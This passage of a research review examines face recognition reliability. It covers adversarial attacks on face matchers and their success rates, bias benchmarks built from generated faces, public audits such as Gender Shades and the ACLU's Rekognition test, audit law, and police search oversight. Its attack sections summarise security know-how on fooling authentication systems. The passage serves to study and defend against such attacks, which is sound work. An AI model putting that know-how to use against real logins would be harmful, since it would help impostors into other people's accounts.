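where δ holds the change to each pixel and ‖δ‖ measures its overall size. For an impostor's picture, the condition becomes s(x + δ, r) ≥ t. Most researchers turn the problem around, as Guo, Qian and colleagues describe in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of such attacks. They fix a maximum size and look for the change within it that does the most damage.

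A developer who wants to reduce refusals has to compare conditions of use, such as backlight, a tilted head or an old reference photograph. If P(c) is the share of genuine logins that take place under condition c, and FNMR(c) is the FNMR under that condition, the developer looks for the condition that gives the largest value of

P(c) × FNMR(c).

Suppose a million customers each log in once, 2% of them have a bright window behind them, and the FNMR for these pictures is 20%. The system refuses 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 4,000 people in backlight. If the FNMR is 1% for everyone else, it refuses another 9,800. Backlit logins are 2% of the total but account for 29% of the refusals, so the developer should probably start with backlight. A pixel pattern that always causes a refusal but turns up by accident once in a trillion logins would add, on average, a millionth of a refusal.

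The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks, shows why accidents rarely produce adversarial patterns. The attacker calculates whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the score, then shifts every value by the same small amount in the harmful direction. A colour picture of 160 by 160 pixels has 76,800 values, and all their small effects add up. If camera noise shifts the same values by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel out. When all values influence the score about equally, the noise typically has 1/√76,800, or about 1/277, of the attack's total effect. This calculation treats the score as a linear function of the pixels, which is only roughly true, but the difference is so large that ordinary noise is very unlikely to imitate the attack.

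### Changed pixels

Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023), in *AdvBiom*, tested how well pixel attacks carry over from one matcher to another. They used FaceNet, a public matcher from 2015, to design the changes, and then submitted the altered LFW photographs to other matchers, including two anonymous commercial ones. Besides the fast gradient sign method, they tried projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. They also trained an image generator of their own, AdvBiom, to alter mainly the eyes, eyebrows and nose. The table gives success rates at an FMR of 0.1%:

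| Goal and method | FaceNet | Commercial matcher A | Commercial matcher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a match, fast gradient sign | 99.96% | 32.5% | 18.8% |
| Avoid a match, projected gradient descent | 99.7% | 18.7% | 1.5% |
| Avoid a match, AdvBiom | 99.7% | 83.0% | 60.7% |
| Impersonate someone, fast gradient sign | 13.0% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| Impersonate someone, projected gradient descent | 76.8% | 1.8% | 12.5% |
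| Impersonate someone, AdvBiom | 20.9% | 20.8% | 19.9% |

Projected gradient descent almost always avoided a match with FaceNet but succeeded only 1.5% of the time against matcher B. The attack may have caused few of those successes, because the success rate counts every genuine pair that scores below the threshold, including pairs that would have failed to match without the attack. AdvBiom transferred much better, so an attacker doesn't always need the target's own model.

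Someone trying to get into a bank account has to impersonate the account holder, which was much harder. AdvBiom succeeded about one time in five, at a false match rate ten times the limit in the NIST guidelines. A stricter threshold would presumably have stopped more attempts. The public matchers in the study date from 2015 to 2019, so the percentages describe older systems.

An attacker who has altered individual pixels must also bypass the camera to submit the file, usually through an injection attack. Jain and colleagues describe another method, in which an attacker submits an altered photograph at enrolment so that his real face later matches the wrong identity.

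Developers can defend a matcher by training it on pictures altered to fool it, a method called adversarial training. In an experiment that Jain and colleagues review, this reduced accuracy on unaltered LFW photographs from 99.13% to 98.27%, which roughly doubled the error rate. They also report that defences work poorly against types of alteration that were not in the training data. Adversarial training may therefore make a product worse for genuine customers while protecting it only against known attacks.

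### Beards, glasses and generated edits

An attacker who stands in front of the camera needs changes in appearance that still work when the lighting and viewing angle vary. In an early example, Sharif and colleagues fooled a face recognition system with a pattern printed on spectacle frames. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (Saha and Sim, 2022) reports that they used detailed knowledge of the model to design the glasses.

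Saha and Sim looked for changes that would not alarm a security guard, such as a beard, a scar, a mole or ordinary glasses. They photographed the first of three attackers with 48 combinations of facial hair, marks, expressions and glasses, and trained software to generate further versions of his face. A search program submitted one version to the matcher, read the best-matching identity and its score, adjusted the features and tried again, without needing to know how the matcher worked.

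With a gallery of 40 people, all three attackers could impersonate several people they had chosen in advance. They failed when the intended victim was a different sex or race. The attack therefore seems to work mainly by making two fairly similar people look more alike.

The thresholds are a weak point of the experiment. Saha and Sim took them from the matchers' instructions and checked one of them with only 35 people in each group. Even if they had compared all 595 possible pairs of 35 people without a false match, the rule of 3 would put the upper bound on the FMR at about 0.5%. Some of the successful attacks might have failed at the thresholds banks use.

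Image generators let researchers search a wider range of changes. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, used StyleGAN, which turns a list of 512 numbers into a picture of a face. Moving this list in certain directions changes the pose, apparent age, gender, smile or glasses. The researchers set a maximum change εᵢ for each attribute and required the combined changes δᵢ to satisfy

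Σ (δᵢ / εᵢ)² ≤ 1.

A face could therefore change fully in one attribute or partly in several. Within these limits, the researchers took 5,000 of 100,000 generated people and searched for a version of each face that the matcher would assign to someone else. ArcFace, a public matcher from 2019, still recognised 84.9% of them, and two versions of FaceNet recognised 76.9% and 71.0%. The search used most of the permitted change on glasses.

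These figures describe identification without a threshold, where the matcher failed whenever another of the 100,000 people scored higher than the correct person. With a million people to choose from, the matchers recognised only about 70%. Login software compares the face with one claimed identity, so the same edit might not cause a failure.

It is also unclear whether the edited faces still show the same person. Pérez and colleagues set the limits on edits by looking at many generated pictures and judging which changes preserved identity. They allowed a small change in apparent gender. Deb and colleagues found that an earlier attribute-editing attack defeated ArcFace but changed who the person seemed to be. If an edit makes Anna look like her sister, the matcher should reject the edited image, and the test should not count the rejection as an error.

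### Random inputs

An attacker may not need to search. In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) submitted random numbers to systems that use a separate classifier for each user. The developer trains each classifier to accept its user and reject everyone else, using templates from that user and from other people.

Zhao and colleagues explain the weakness using the example of a system that measures a single feature between 0 and 1. All the user's samples lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it, so the classifier puts the boundary at 0.5. It makes no errors on real people but accepts half of all random numbers in that range. Real templates have many more dimensions, and almost all of the space they could occupy contains no training data. A classifier can assign this empty space to the user without increasing its measured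 error.

To test this with faces, the researchers trained four kinds of classifier for each of 100 people, using templates of 512 numbers. They then submitted a million random templates and, separately, 100,000 pictures made of random pixels. They set each system to its equal error rate, where it wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the user:

| Classifier | Equal error rate | Random templates accepted | Random pictures accepted |
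|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 5% | 15% | 12% |
| Radial support vector machine | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Random forest | 3% | 78% | 2% |
| Neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 10% |

The random forest accepted only 3% of real impostors, but an attacker would need fewer than two random templates on average to get past it. The radial support vector machine resisted random templates but accepted random pictures about twice as often as real impostors. The researchers also tested voice, gait and touchscreen systems. In nine of the 16 combinations of trait and classifier, the average acceptance rate for random templates was higher than the equal error rate.

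Most face logins compare two templates directly, which makes random templates much less dangerous. In a test with artificial data, Zhao and colleagues found that a matcher based on cosine similarity accepted almost none of them, though it made more errors with simulated users. Geometry helps explain the low acceptance rate. The cosine between a randomly oriented vector of 512 numbers and a fixed template is typically about 1/√512, or 0.044. A threshold of 0.34, like the one Dai and colleagues used in their benchmark study, is nearly eight times as high. This argument does not cover random pictures, because a neural network may give many of them similar templates. A working face detector should reject such pictures, but Zhao and colleagues sent them straight to the network.

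They could reduce the problem by adding artificial templates to the training data as examples to reject. The random forest's acceptance rate fell from 78% to almost zero, with no increase in its equal error rate. But the linear support vector machine then accepted 14% of random pictures, slightly more than before. That rate fell to almost zero only after the researchers also added templates from random pictures to the training data. Like adversarial training, this defence worked best against inputs the developers had anticipated.

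### When the worst case matters

Attackers choose their inputs, so the rarity of an input in ordinary use does not protect an account. If A is the set of attacks that someone can actually carry out, the relevant risk is

max over a in A of P(success | a),

and the average over ordinary impostors can be far lower. For example, five independent attempts at an FMR of 0.1% give an ordinary impostor a 0.5% chance of success. With the 20% success rate of AdvBiom's impersonation attack, the chance would be 67%. This is the same reason ISO has testers report the most successful kind of fake. For security, worst-case search is the right test, provided that the search covers what real attackers can do.

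The attacks differ greatly in what they require:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | How the input reaches the matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | The matcher's internal parameters, or a similar model to practise on | Injected file or altered enrolment photograph |
| Beards, marks and glasses | The identity and score that the matcher returns | Camera, if the attacker can reproduce the look |
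| Generated attribute edits | The matcher's internal parameters and an image generator | Injected file |
| Random templates | The username, and the length and range of the template | Direct access to the software after feature extraction |
| Random pictures | The username and the range of pixel values | Direct access to the software before feature extraction |

A well-designed login withholds much of this information. In *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*, Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018) point out that such systems normally return only yes or no and limit the number of attempts, so many attacks on image classifiers do not transfer directly. Their attack used only yes-or-no answers and needed up to 130 queries. Deb and colleagues describe another attack that needs at least 1,000 queries. The delays NIST guidelines require after repeated failures would slow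 both attacks considerably. But an attacker who has a copy of the matcher, perhaps extracted from a phone app, can search offline and use the login only for the final attempt.

A failed search also does not prove that a system is secure. Pérez and colleagues ran a second search for the smallest change that would fool the matcher. It found a successful edit for all 5,000 faces, but for ArcFace only three of these edits were within the limits meant to preserve identity. The original search had found about 755 such edits for ArcFace. A tester who ran only the second search would have concluded that ArcFace was almost immune.

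Some methods can prove that no attack exists within a given range. Pérez and colleagues tried one that averages a matcher's decision over many random attribute changes. The guarantee applies to this averaged version, not to the original matcher, and it covered the full range of allowed edits for only a few faces. The researchers conclude that stronger attacks can fool these matchers, but the lack of a guarantee does not prove this.

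Worst-case searches can still help developers find ordinary errors by suggesting conditions to test. All three matchers that Pérez and colleagues tested were most sensitive to changes in glasses, and many customers enrol without glasses and log in with them. To estimate how much this matters, a developer could photograph volunteers with and without glasses, measure the FNMR and multiply it by the share of customers who switch.

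### Changing one thing at a time

Photographs of real people make it hard to isolate the cause of an error. If the women in a benchmark turn their heads more often than the men, a higher error rate for women may come from the pose. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used generated faces to separate such effects. They started with 100 random faces and made six versions of each, one man and one woman for each of three apparent races (Black, East Asian and White). They then changed the pose, lighting, expression or age of each version, one attribute at a time. This gave them 10,200 pictures and 48,000 pairs of pictures.

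Because the generated faces do not belong to real people, there is no record of which pictures show the same person. Liang and colleagues asked nine people to judge each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". They discarded the two highest and two lowest scores and labelled the pair with the average of the other five. An earlier study, *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), had collected about 520,000 human ratings of generated faces, but only for attributes of single pictures, such as age and skin colour.

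All three public matchers that Liang and colleagues tested made the fewest errors on White faces. One did much worse on Black women when the pose changed. Changes in pose and expression generally affected the matchers more than changes in age and lighting. Since each group's pictures went through the same edits, differences in how often people smile or turn their heads cannot explain these results.

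The human judgements only partly support the labels. Annotators mostly agreed with the intended identities, and their answers showed no clear differences between demographic groups. But the typical standard deviation among the nine answers was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than one step on a five-point scale. The researchers call this good consistency. Averaging removes some of the disagreement, but the labels still record whether two faces look like the same person. If people consistently mistake two faces for one person, the test will penalise a matcher that tells them apart.

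Liang and colleagues also could not ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world, which matters because people tend to recognise faces from their own group better. They had not yet compared the annotators' answers with answers for photographs of real people. The test is too small to measure the low error rates that a login requires. Each demographic group has about 6,000 pairs of different people, so even zero false matches would support only the claim that the FMR is at most one in 2,000.

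### Checking generated faces against real ones

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, November 2026) makes this comparison with real photographs. It concerns evidence in court, where experts may convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the score is 1,000 times more probable if the photographs show the same person than if they show different people. If an expert uses one conversion for everyone, the ratio will be too high for groups in which photographs of different people tend to get high scores.

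Geradts, a researcher at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. Other software placed them in everyday scenes and degraded the pictures to resemble security footage. Eight face matchers, including a commercial one used in forensic work, compared the pictures. On simulated security stills and video, the matchers falsely matched different people two to three times as often as average if the faces were Afro-Caribbean, South Asian or Southeast Asian, and almost never if they were European.

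Some of this difference could come from the generator. If it makes the faces in one group too similar, even a fair matcher will confuse them more often. There was evidence of this problem: Geradts had to remove 70% of the generated West African candidates as near-duplicates, but only 26% of the Northern European ones. He therefore repeated the analysis with a second generator and with two collections of real celebrity photographs, BFW and RFW. The table shows how far a single conversion distorted the likelihood ratios of the most overstated group relative to the most understated one:

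| Test material | Distortion between the extreme groups |
|---|---|
| Main generator | 5.0 to 8.7 times |
| Second generator, same descriptions of people | 2.3 to 3.0 times |
| Real faces, BFW | 5.9 to 14.8 times |
| Real faces, RFW | 1.6 to 2.3 times |

Geradts concludes that generated faces reliably show the direction of bias but not its size. The real photographs support the claim about direction for the main result, since the ratios were too low for White faces in both collections and too high for Indian faces. The direction was less consistent for Asian faces, whose ratios were too high in BFW and slightly too low in RFW. The second generator's ranking of the groups also agreed only weakly with the ranking for real faces. The sizes are hard to compare because the generated set had 18 groups and the real collections had four, and more groups tend to produce more extreme differences.

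Someone who tests a matcher only on generated passport photographs might also wrongly conclude that it treats all groups equally. Geradts found almost no differences between groups on the generated photographs. On real RFW photographs of good quality, however, the highest group FMR was 6 to 19 times the lowest, and Grother and colleagues had found even larger differences on real immigration photographs.

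### Simulated bad pictures

Developers can add blur, noise or compression to stored photographs to imitate common image problems, then compare the FNMR for the same people before and after the change. Geradts shrank faces to about 64 or 32 pixels across and compressed the smaller ones more heavily. At an FMR of 0.1%, the commercial matcher's FNMR was 13.2% on the undamaged scenes, 17.1% on the degraded stills and 44.0% on simulated video.

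The test used a new threshold for each type of picture, so it would not show the extra false matches that poor pictures can cause at a fixed threshold. The effect of degrading a picture also depends on the original. Degrading the BFW photographs changed the results little because the photographs were already small.

The face detector can exclude the hardest images from the test by failing to find a face in them. At its default setting, the commercial system found no face in 22% of the images, mostly security stills and video with small faces. A different setting reduced this to 3.3%.

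Geradts used SCface, a collection of surveillance-camera photographs of 130 people, to check whether the simulated damage was realistic. He set the conversion from scores to likelihood ratios using only the generated stills, then measured how misleading the ratios were on a scale where 0 is perfect. The result was 0.020, compared with 0.018 when he used SCface to set the conversion. In both cases, about 0.5% of pairs gave misleading evidence.

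This is good evidence that simulated pictures can help calibrate a real system, but it comes from one small collection of mostly Croatian people. Geradts also chose the successful procedure after comparing several, and one alternative gave 4% to 7% of pairs of different people a ratio that wrongly favoured a match. The check does not show that the simulated FNMRs were accurate. To test their accuracy, a developer would need to photograph the same people under the real condition, as Howard and colleagues did in near darkness, and compare the results with those from artificially darkened pictures.

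### Searching for lookalikes

The DHS trials matched people by age, sex and race. A developer can find closer resemblances by comparing each person in a large collection with every other person and keeping the pairs with the highest similarity scores.

A person then has to check these pairs, because labelling mistakes also rank near the top, as the duplicate photographs in MS1MV3 did. The developer should also avoid choosing the pairs with only the matcher under test. That would select the pairs on which this matcher performs worst, so a competing matcher would look better even if it made just as many errors on other pairs. Geradts recommends selecting test pairs with several matchers and having an expert inspect them.

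Geradts also generated lookalikes. Between 74% and 84% of the lookalike pairs received a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly favours a match, and 7% to 9% received a ratio above 100. When he generated two "twins" from the same description, the matchers declared a match in 47% to 66% of passport comparisons. The matchers therefore often fail to distinguish very similar generated faces. Geradts notes that the generated twins are not real siblings, so these rates do not measure how often real relatives would match.

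Developers also have to weight the error rate on selected lookalikes by how common such pairs are. Suppose a developer selects the most similar 0.1% of pairs in a representative collection, and the matcher falsely matches 20% of them. These pairs alone contribute 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002 to the FMR, or one in 5,000, which is twice the limit in the NIST guidelines. But if the likely impostor is a customer's sister, the 20% may be closer to the actual risk than the overall FMR is, and only a test with real sisters can measure that risk.

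## Outside audits through public interfaces

Several companies sell face analysis to software developers as an online service. A developer sends a photograph through an application programming interface (API) and receives an answer, such as the person's estimated age or the most similar face in a gallery. An auditor with an ordinary account can send the service photographs for which she knows the correct answers and count the mistakes. Researchers call this a black-box audit because she sees only the inputs and outputs.

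An audit through a public interface does not require the company's help, and the auditor can name the product, whereas the GSA and DHS did not name the products they tested. But the most influential of these audits tested whether software could tell men from women. Face login does not require classifying gender, so these audits are only indirect evidence about authentication.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

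Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Existing face collections contained few dark-skinned women, so they gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers combined these into a lighter and a darker group. The table shows how often each service got the gender wrong in spring 2017:

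| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these rates as the share of a service's predictions that were wrong, but its South African figures are consistent only if they measure the share of each group that the service misclassified.

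A small test was enough because the errors were common. The collection has about 271 darker-skinned women, which gives IBM's 34.7% error rate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 40%. A face matcher with a false match rate of one in 10,000 would produce only about four false matches across the roughly 37,000 pairs these women form.

Pose and lighting varied more in the pictures from Rwanda and Senegal, which could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent and included both skin groups. The services still misclassified 24% to 36% of darker women and at most 1.6% of lighter women or men. However, only 91 of the South Africans were in the lighter group.

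The researchers sent their results to the three companies about seven weeks before the press reported them, much as security researchers warn a company about a software flaw before publishing it. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions, and the gap between the best and worst group had shrunk:

| Service | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
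|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did worse than Microsoft and Face++. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos 22.5%. This suggests that being publicly named in the first audit pushed companies to improve, but Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not compare rates of improvement. They also left out of their analysis any faces that a service failed to detect. As the DHS kiosk trial showed, a detector can miss darker faces more often, and an audit that drops those cases will understate the difference.

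In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, AWS disputed the findings, mainly arguing that Rekognition, Amazon's face service, uses different technology and training data for gender classification and for face matching. This objection is sound, because a matcher may correctly match two photographs of a woman even if a classifier misclassifies her as a man in both. Buolamwini and Gebru had also left verification and identification to future work. NIST's 2019 results for matching only partly resemble those of the gender audits. Women had more false positives, but Black people had some of the lowest false negative rates in police photographs.

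Amazon's own evidence was limited. AWS tested a version released after the August audit on 12,000 images and reported no significant differences in gender classification between six ethnic groups. It also searched for parliamentary portraits among a million other faces and found no false positives at its recommended threshold, but it did not state how many searches it ran or how many genuine matches the software missed.

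### The ACLU's test of Amazon's face matching

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California had already tested Rekognition's face matching in July 2018. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every member of the US Congress, using Amazon's default threshold, a "confidence" of 80%. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members to people in the arrest photographs, an FPIR of 5.2%.

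Amazon replied that the threshold was too low for police work. A spokesperson first recommended at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Wood (2018) then wrote in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* that the company advised 99%, and defended 80% as suitable for general use. Amazon also repeated the test with a gallery 30 times as large and reported no misidentifications. If it searched for all 535 members, the upper limit on the FPIR is about 0.6% by the rule of 3.

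The ACLU answered that Amazon applies Rekognition's 80% default without asking customers how they will use it. It also pointed out that Amazon's website showed 80% in an example of "Face-Based User Verification", and asked why Amazon would show that figure if it was too low to identify anyone reliably.

By the formula that links the FPIR to the FMR, an FPIR of 5.2% with 25,000 faces implies an FMR of about one in 465,000. Even if similar impostors matched 11 times as often, as they did with the median system in the DHS Rally, the rate would be about one in 42,000, still below the NIST limit for logins. The same threshold can therefore be acceptable for comparing one person with one reference but far too low for searching a police gallery. This is a rough estimate from 28 errors, and it does not show that every demographic group would meet the limit.

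Amazon's recommended threshold of 99% also did not match how police used the product. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* cites a 2017 blog post by Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, that set the threshold at 85%. The sheriff's office later said that it used no threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. POGO, a US watchdog group, reports in *About Face* that the office's system returned the five most similar faces, however low their scores. An audit at 99% would have better reflected Amazon's advice, but the public would have learned little from it about searches in Oregon.

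The evidence on race is weaker than the headline number. Snow reports that people of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. If race made no difference, a share that high would occur in fewer than two in 100 such tests. But he gives no demographic breakdown of the arrest photographs. If a large share of them showed Black people, Black members of Congress would have had more chances of a false match even if the software had the same FMR for everyone.

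### Celebrity names and noisy pictures

Later audits covered more tasks. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, built CelebSET, a collection of 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, with equal numbers of darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men. They used it to test Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. The gap between the best and worst group was again largest where nobody had looked before:

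| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 19.1 points |
| Age | 29.5 points | 29.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Celebrity's name | 3.9 points | 6.7 points | 10.5 points |

Naming a celebrity is a form of identification, but the software can only return names on the company's list. Each group in CelebSET has 20 people, so one missing name would lower that group's accuracy by five percentage points. Amazon does not publish its list, so an outside auditor cannot tell whether Amazon's 6.7-point gap comes from the face matcher or from the choice of celebrities.

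In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) reused CelebSET and found that Amazon's and Microsoft's accuracy on age had fallen by 17 and 21 percentage points. Stricter scoring, rather than worse services, could account for much of the drop. Raji and colleagues had allowed "an 8-year acceptance margin", which Jaiswal and colleagues took to mean four years either side of the true age, but the earlier team may have allowed eight years either side.

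Jaiswal and colleagues then altered the pictures with filters from GIMP, a free image editor. They called this an adversarial audit, but they chose the filters by hand instead of searching for the most harmful change. One filter moved pixels around slightly, and another added coloured noise. The table shows how many faces the services still detected with coloured noise:

| Service | CelebSET, of 1,600 | FairFace, of 7,000 |
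|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20 | 6,229 |
| Face++ | 318 | 2,461 |
| Microsoft | 683 | 2,163 |

The gender accuracy of Amazon's service fell below 2% on the noisy CelebSET pictures, mainly because the service found almost no faces. On FairFace, a collection of Flickr photographs, it found most of the faces, but its accuracy still fell by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers used the same noise setting for both collections and could not see inside the service to find out why the results differed so much.

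The audit shows that a service can do well on clean pictures and fail on altered ones, but not how often this happens in practice, because nobody checked whether the filters resemble the output of real cameras. Jaiswal and colleagues also left identity matching to later work, so their results cannot be converted into false match or false non-match rates.

### Ethical problems of auditing

An audit can harm the people it is meant to protect. Auditors need many faces from groups that existing collections neglect, and few of those people have agreed to take part. Raji and colleagues cite IBM's Diversity in Faces, a collection of Flickr photographs whose subjects had not consented to its use for face recognition. To balance their own benchmark, CelebSET, they had to draw more heavily on the few available photographs of Black celebrities, so each of these was about twice as likely to be included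 as a photograph of a white celebrity. They could not realistically ask the celebrities for consent, and letting people withdraw later would change the benchmark between audits.

The choice of groups also causes problems. The lighter women in CelebSET were 32 years old on average and the darker men 41, so a difference in their results may reflect age. A collection balanced by sex and skin tone can still leave out other groups. CelebSET contains no children, for legal reasons, and its two gender labels exclude non-binary people. Raji and colleagues also question whether auditors should encourage companies to perfect gender classification at all, because it can harm transgender people even when it is correct.

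Publishing the test faces lets other researchers check the result, but it also lets companies train on them. Companies may fix only the task that auditors measured, as the gaps for age suggest. Others may restrict access. IBM removed face recognition from its public interface in September 2019, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after the second audit. These changes kept some developers away from flawed products but made it harder to audit versions that business customers might still be using.

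Raji and colleagues conclude that a good audit result cannot justify deploying a system, although a bad one can justify stopping its use. This conclusion matters because lawmakers had begun to propose benchmark results as a condition for permitting face recognition. Raji and colleagues also recommend examining how a company collects data, tests its product and documents its limits.

### What an outside auditor cannot see

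Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors of AI systems in general need more than the ability to send queries. The first two columns below follow their categories, and the third applies them to face matching:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What it could add for face matching |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Error rates on the auditor's pictures |
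| Grey-box | Some internal values | Templates, which show whether a group's faces lie too close together |
| White-box | The whole model, with permission to modify it | Stronger searches for attacks, and separate tests of each component |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, internal tests and deployment details | Overlap between training and test faces, and the threshold in use |

Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot prove the absence of a failure without further assumptions. A company that knows the test can also change its system's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. And an auditor who sees only the final answer may not know which component failed. Amazon confirmed this limit when it wrote that nobody could test Rekognition's components in isolation under realistic conditions.

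Companies worry that deeper access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on a model remotely without copying it, or work on the company's premises under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They expect few companies to offer this unless the law requires it.

Auditors can measure ordinary errors without access to the model's internals. NIST does so using millions of labelled photographs and the similarity scores it receives. An auditor of a bank's login mainly lacks the deployed threshold, the number of refused customers and a way to find out which refusals were mistakes. All of this is information about the deployment, and much of it belongs to the bank, not the software developer.

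Most authentication products do not allow the black-box audits described here. Suppliers sell these products under contract to banks and agencies, and phone makers build face unlock into the device. The liveness check should reject an auditor's stored portraits, and bypassing the camera to submit them would be an injection attack. Outside auditors who want to test a complete login therefore have to recruit volunteers, as the GSA did, and this costs far more than $12.33.

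### Contracts, data protection and the EU AI Act

An auditor who opens a developer account accepts the company's terms of use, which may forbid audits. In the United States, auditors have also worried about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which reduced the risk for people who merely break terms of use. The company can still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

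The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the photographs auditors can use as test material. A photograph becomes biometric data when software processes it to identify a particular person. Such data are specially protected, as are data that reveal ethnic origin, so an auditor needs explicit consent or another exception, such as one for scientific research, to use them. The people whose error rates most need checking may therefore be the hardest to include lawfully, and publishing their photographs for others to reuse is even harder.

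The EU's AI Act classes remote biometric identification, which picks people out without their active involvement, as high-risk and bans police from using it in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, document accuracy and give authorities access to records. The remote identification category excludes any system whose sole purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be, so most face logins are exempt from these duties. Other rules may still apply, such as the testing requirements for qualified trust service providers.

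As adopted in 2024, the Act permits providers of high-risk systems, but not independent auditors, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until as late as December 2027. Whenever they start, the duties would not help independent researchers inspect closed products, because the Act gives powers of inspection to public authorities.

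### Published audits in Latin America, Africa and Asia

Published audits are rare even where governments use AI widely. In July 2026, *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard) counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments by outside evaluators over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The count covers all kinds of AI, not just biometrics, and falls to between 10 and 15 under the strictest definition. Researchers had documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, though it is unclear how many are in use.

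Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for the audit organisation Eticas and want funders to require independent audits, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They may also have missed reports. But two of the three audits that Eticas completed in Latin America were never released, which supports the claim that audits often stay hidden. They found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

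Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three academic audits in South Asia, all from India, which tested commercial interfaces rather than government-deployed systems. They write that all three audits found much worse performance on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. This does not fit the audit by Jaiswal and colleagues, in which all three services classified gender correctly at least 90% of the time on unaltered portraits of 142 people from New Delhi. Accuracy fell sharply for Amazon and Face++ only when the researchers added a newspaper-print effect, which also caused large drops on American faces.

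One of the few cases that concerned deployed face recognition came from a lawsuit in Buenos Aires, where the law allowed officials to use a face recognition system only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations showed in 2022 that officials had run queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and a court declared the system unconstitutional. Testing the system with photographs could not have revealed those queries, because the fault lay in how officials used it.

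## Inspections, logs and wrong matches in searches by police and shops

The court in Buenos Aires learned of the forbidden queries because its experts could examine the system's records. With such access, an inspector can follow a police search from the first request to an arrest:

| Record | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|
| Request | Who asked for the search, and for which investigation |
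| Search image | Whether it shows the suspect clearly, and whether anyone edited or replaced it |
| Gallery and settings | Whether police may use these photographs, and which software version and threshold they used |
| Candidates and review | Which faces the software returned, who compared them and who approved the result |
| Follow-up | What other evidence investigators gathered before they acted |
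| Outcome | Whether the software had suggested the right person |

The outcome is the hardest to establish. A suspect may plead guilty to a crime he did not commit, and prosecutors may drop a case against someone the software identified correctly. Inspectors therefore learn more about whether staff followed the rules than about how often the software was wrong.

### Missing approvals in New York

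The New York City Police Department (NYPD) compares pictures of suspects with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs, according to its published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026). A second member of the search team must look at each match, and a supervisor must approve it before it goes to detectives. Detectives may treat the match only as a lead, and it does not justify an arrest by itself.

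On 17 November 2026, the city's inspector general for the police reported on the department's use of face recognition. The inspectors found gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping, but the department largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. No supervisor had reviewed the result in about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) adds that investigators reportedly broke department policy by using photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects. It also says the inspectors made 17 recommendations.

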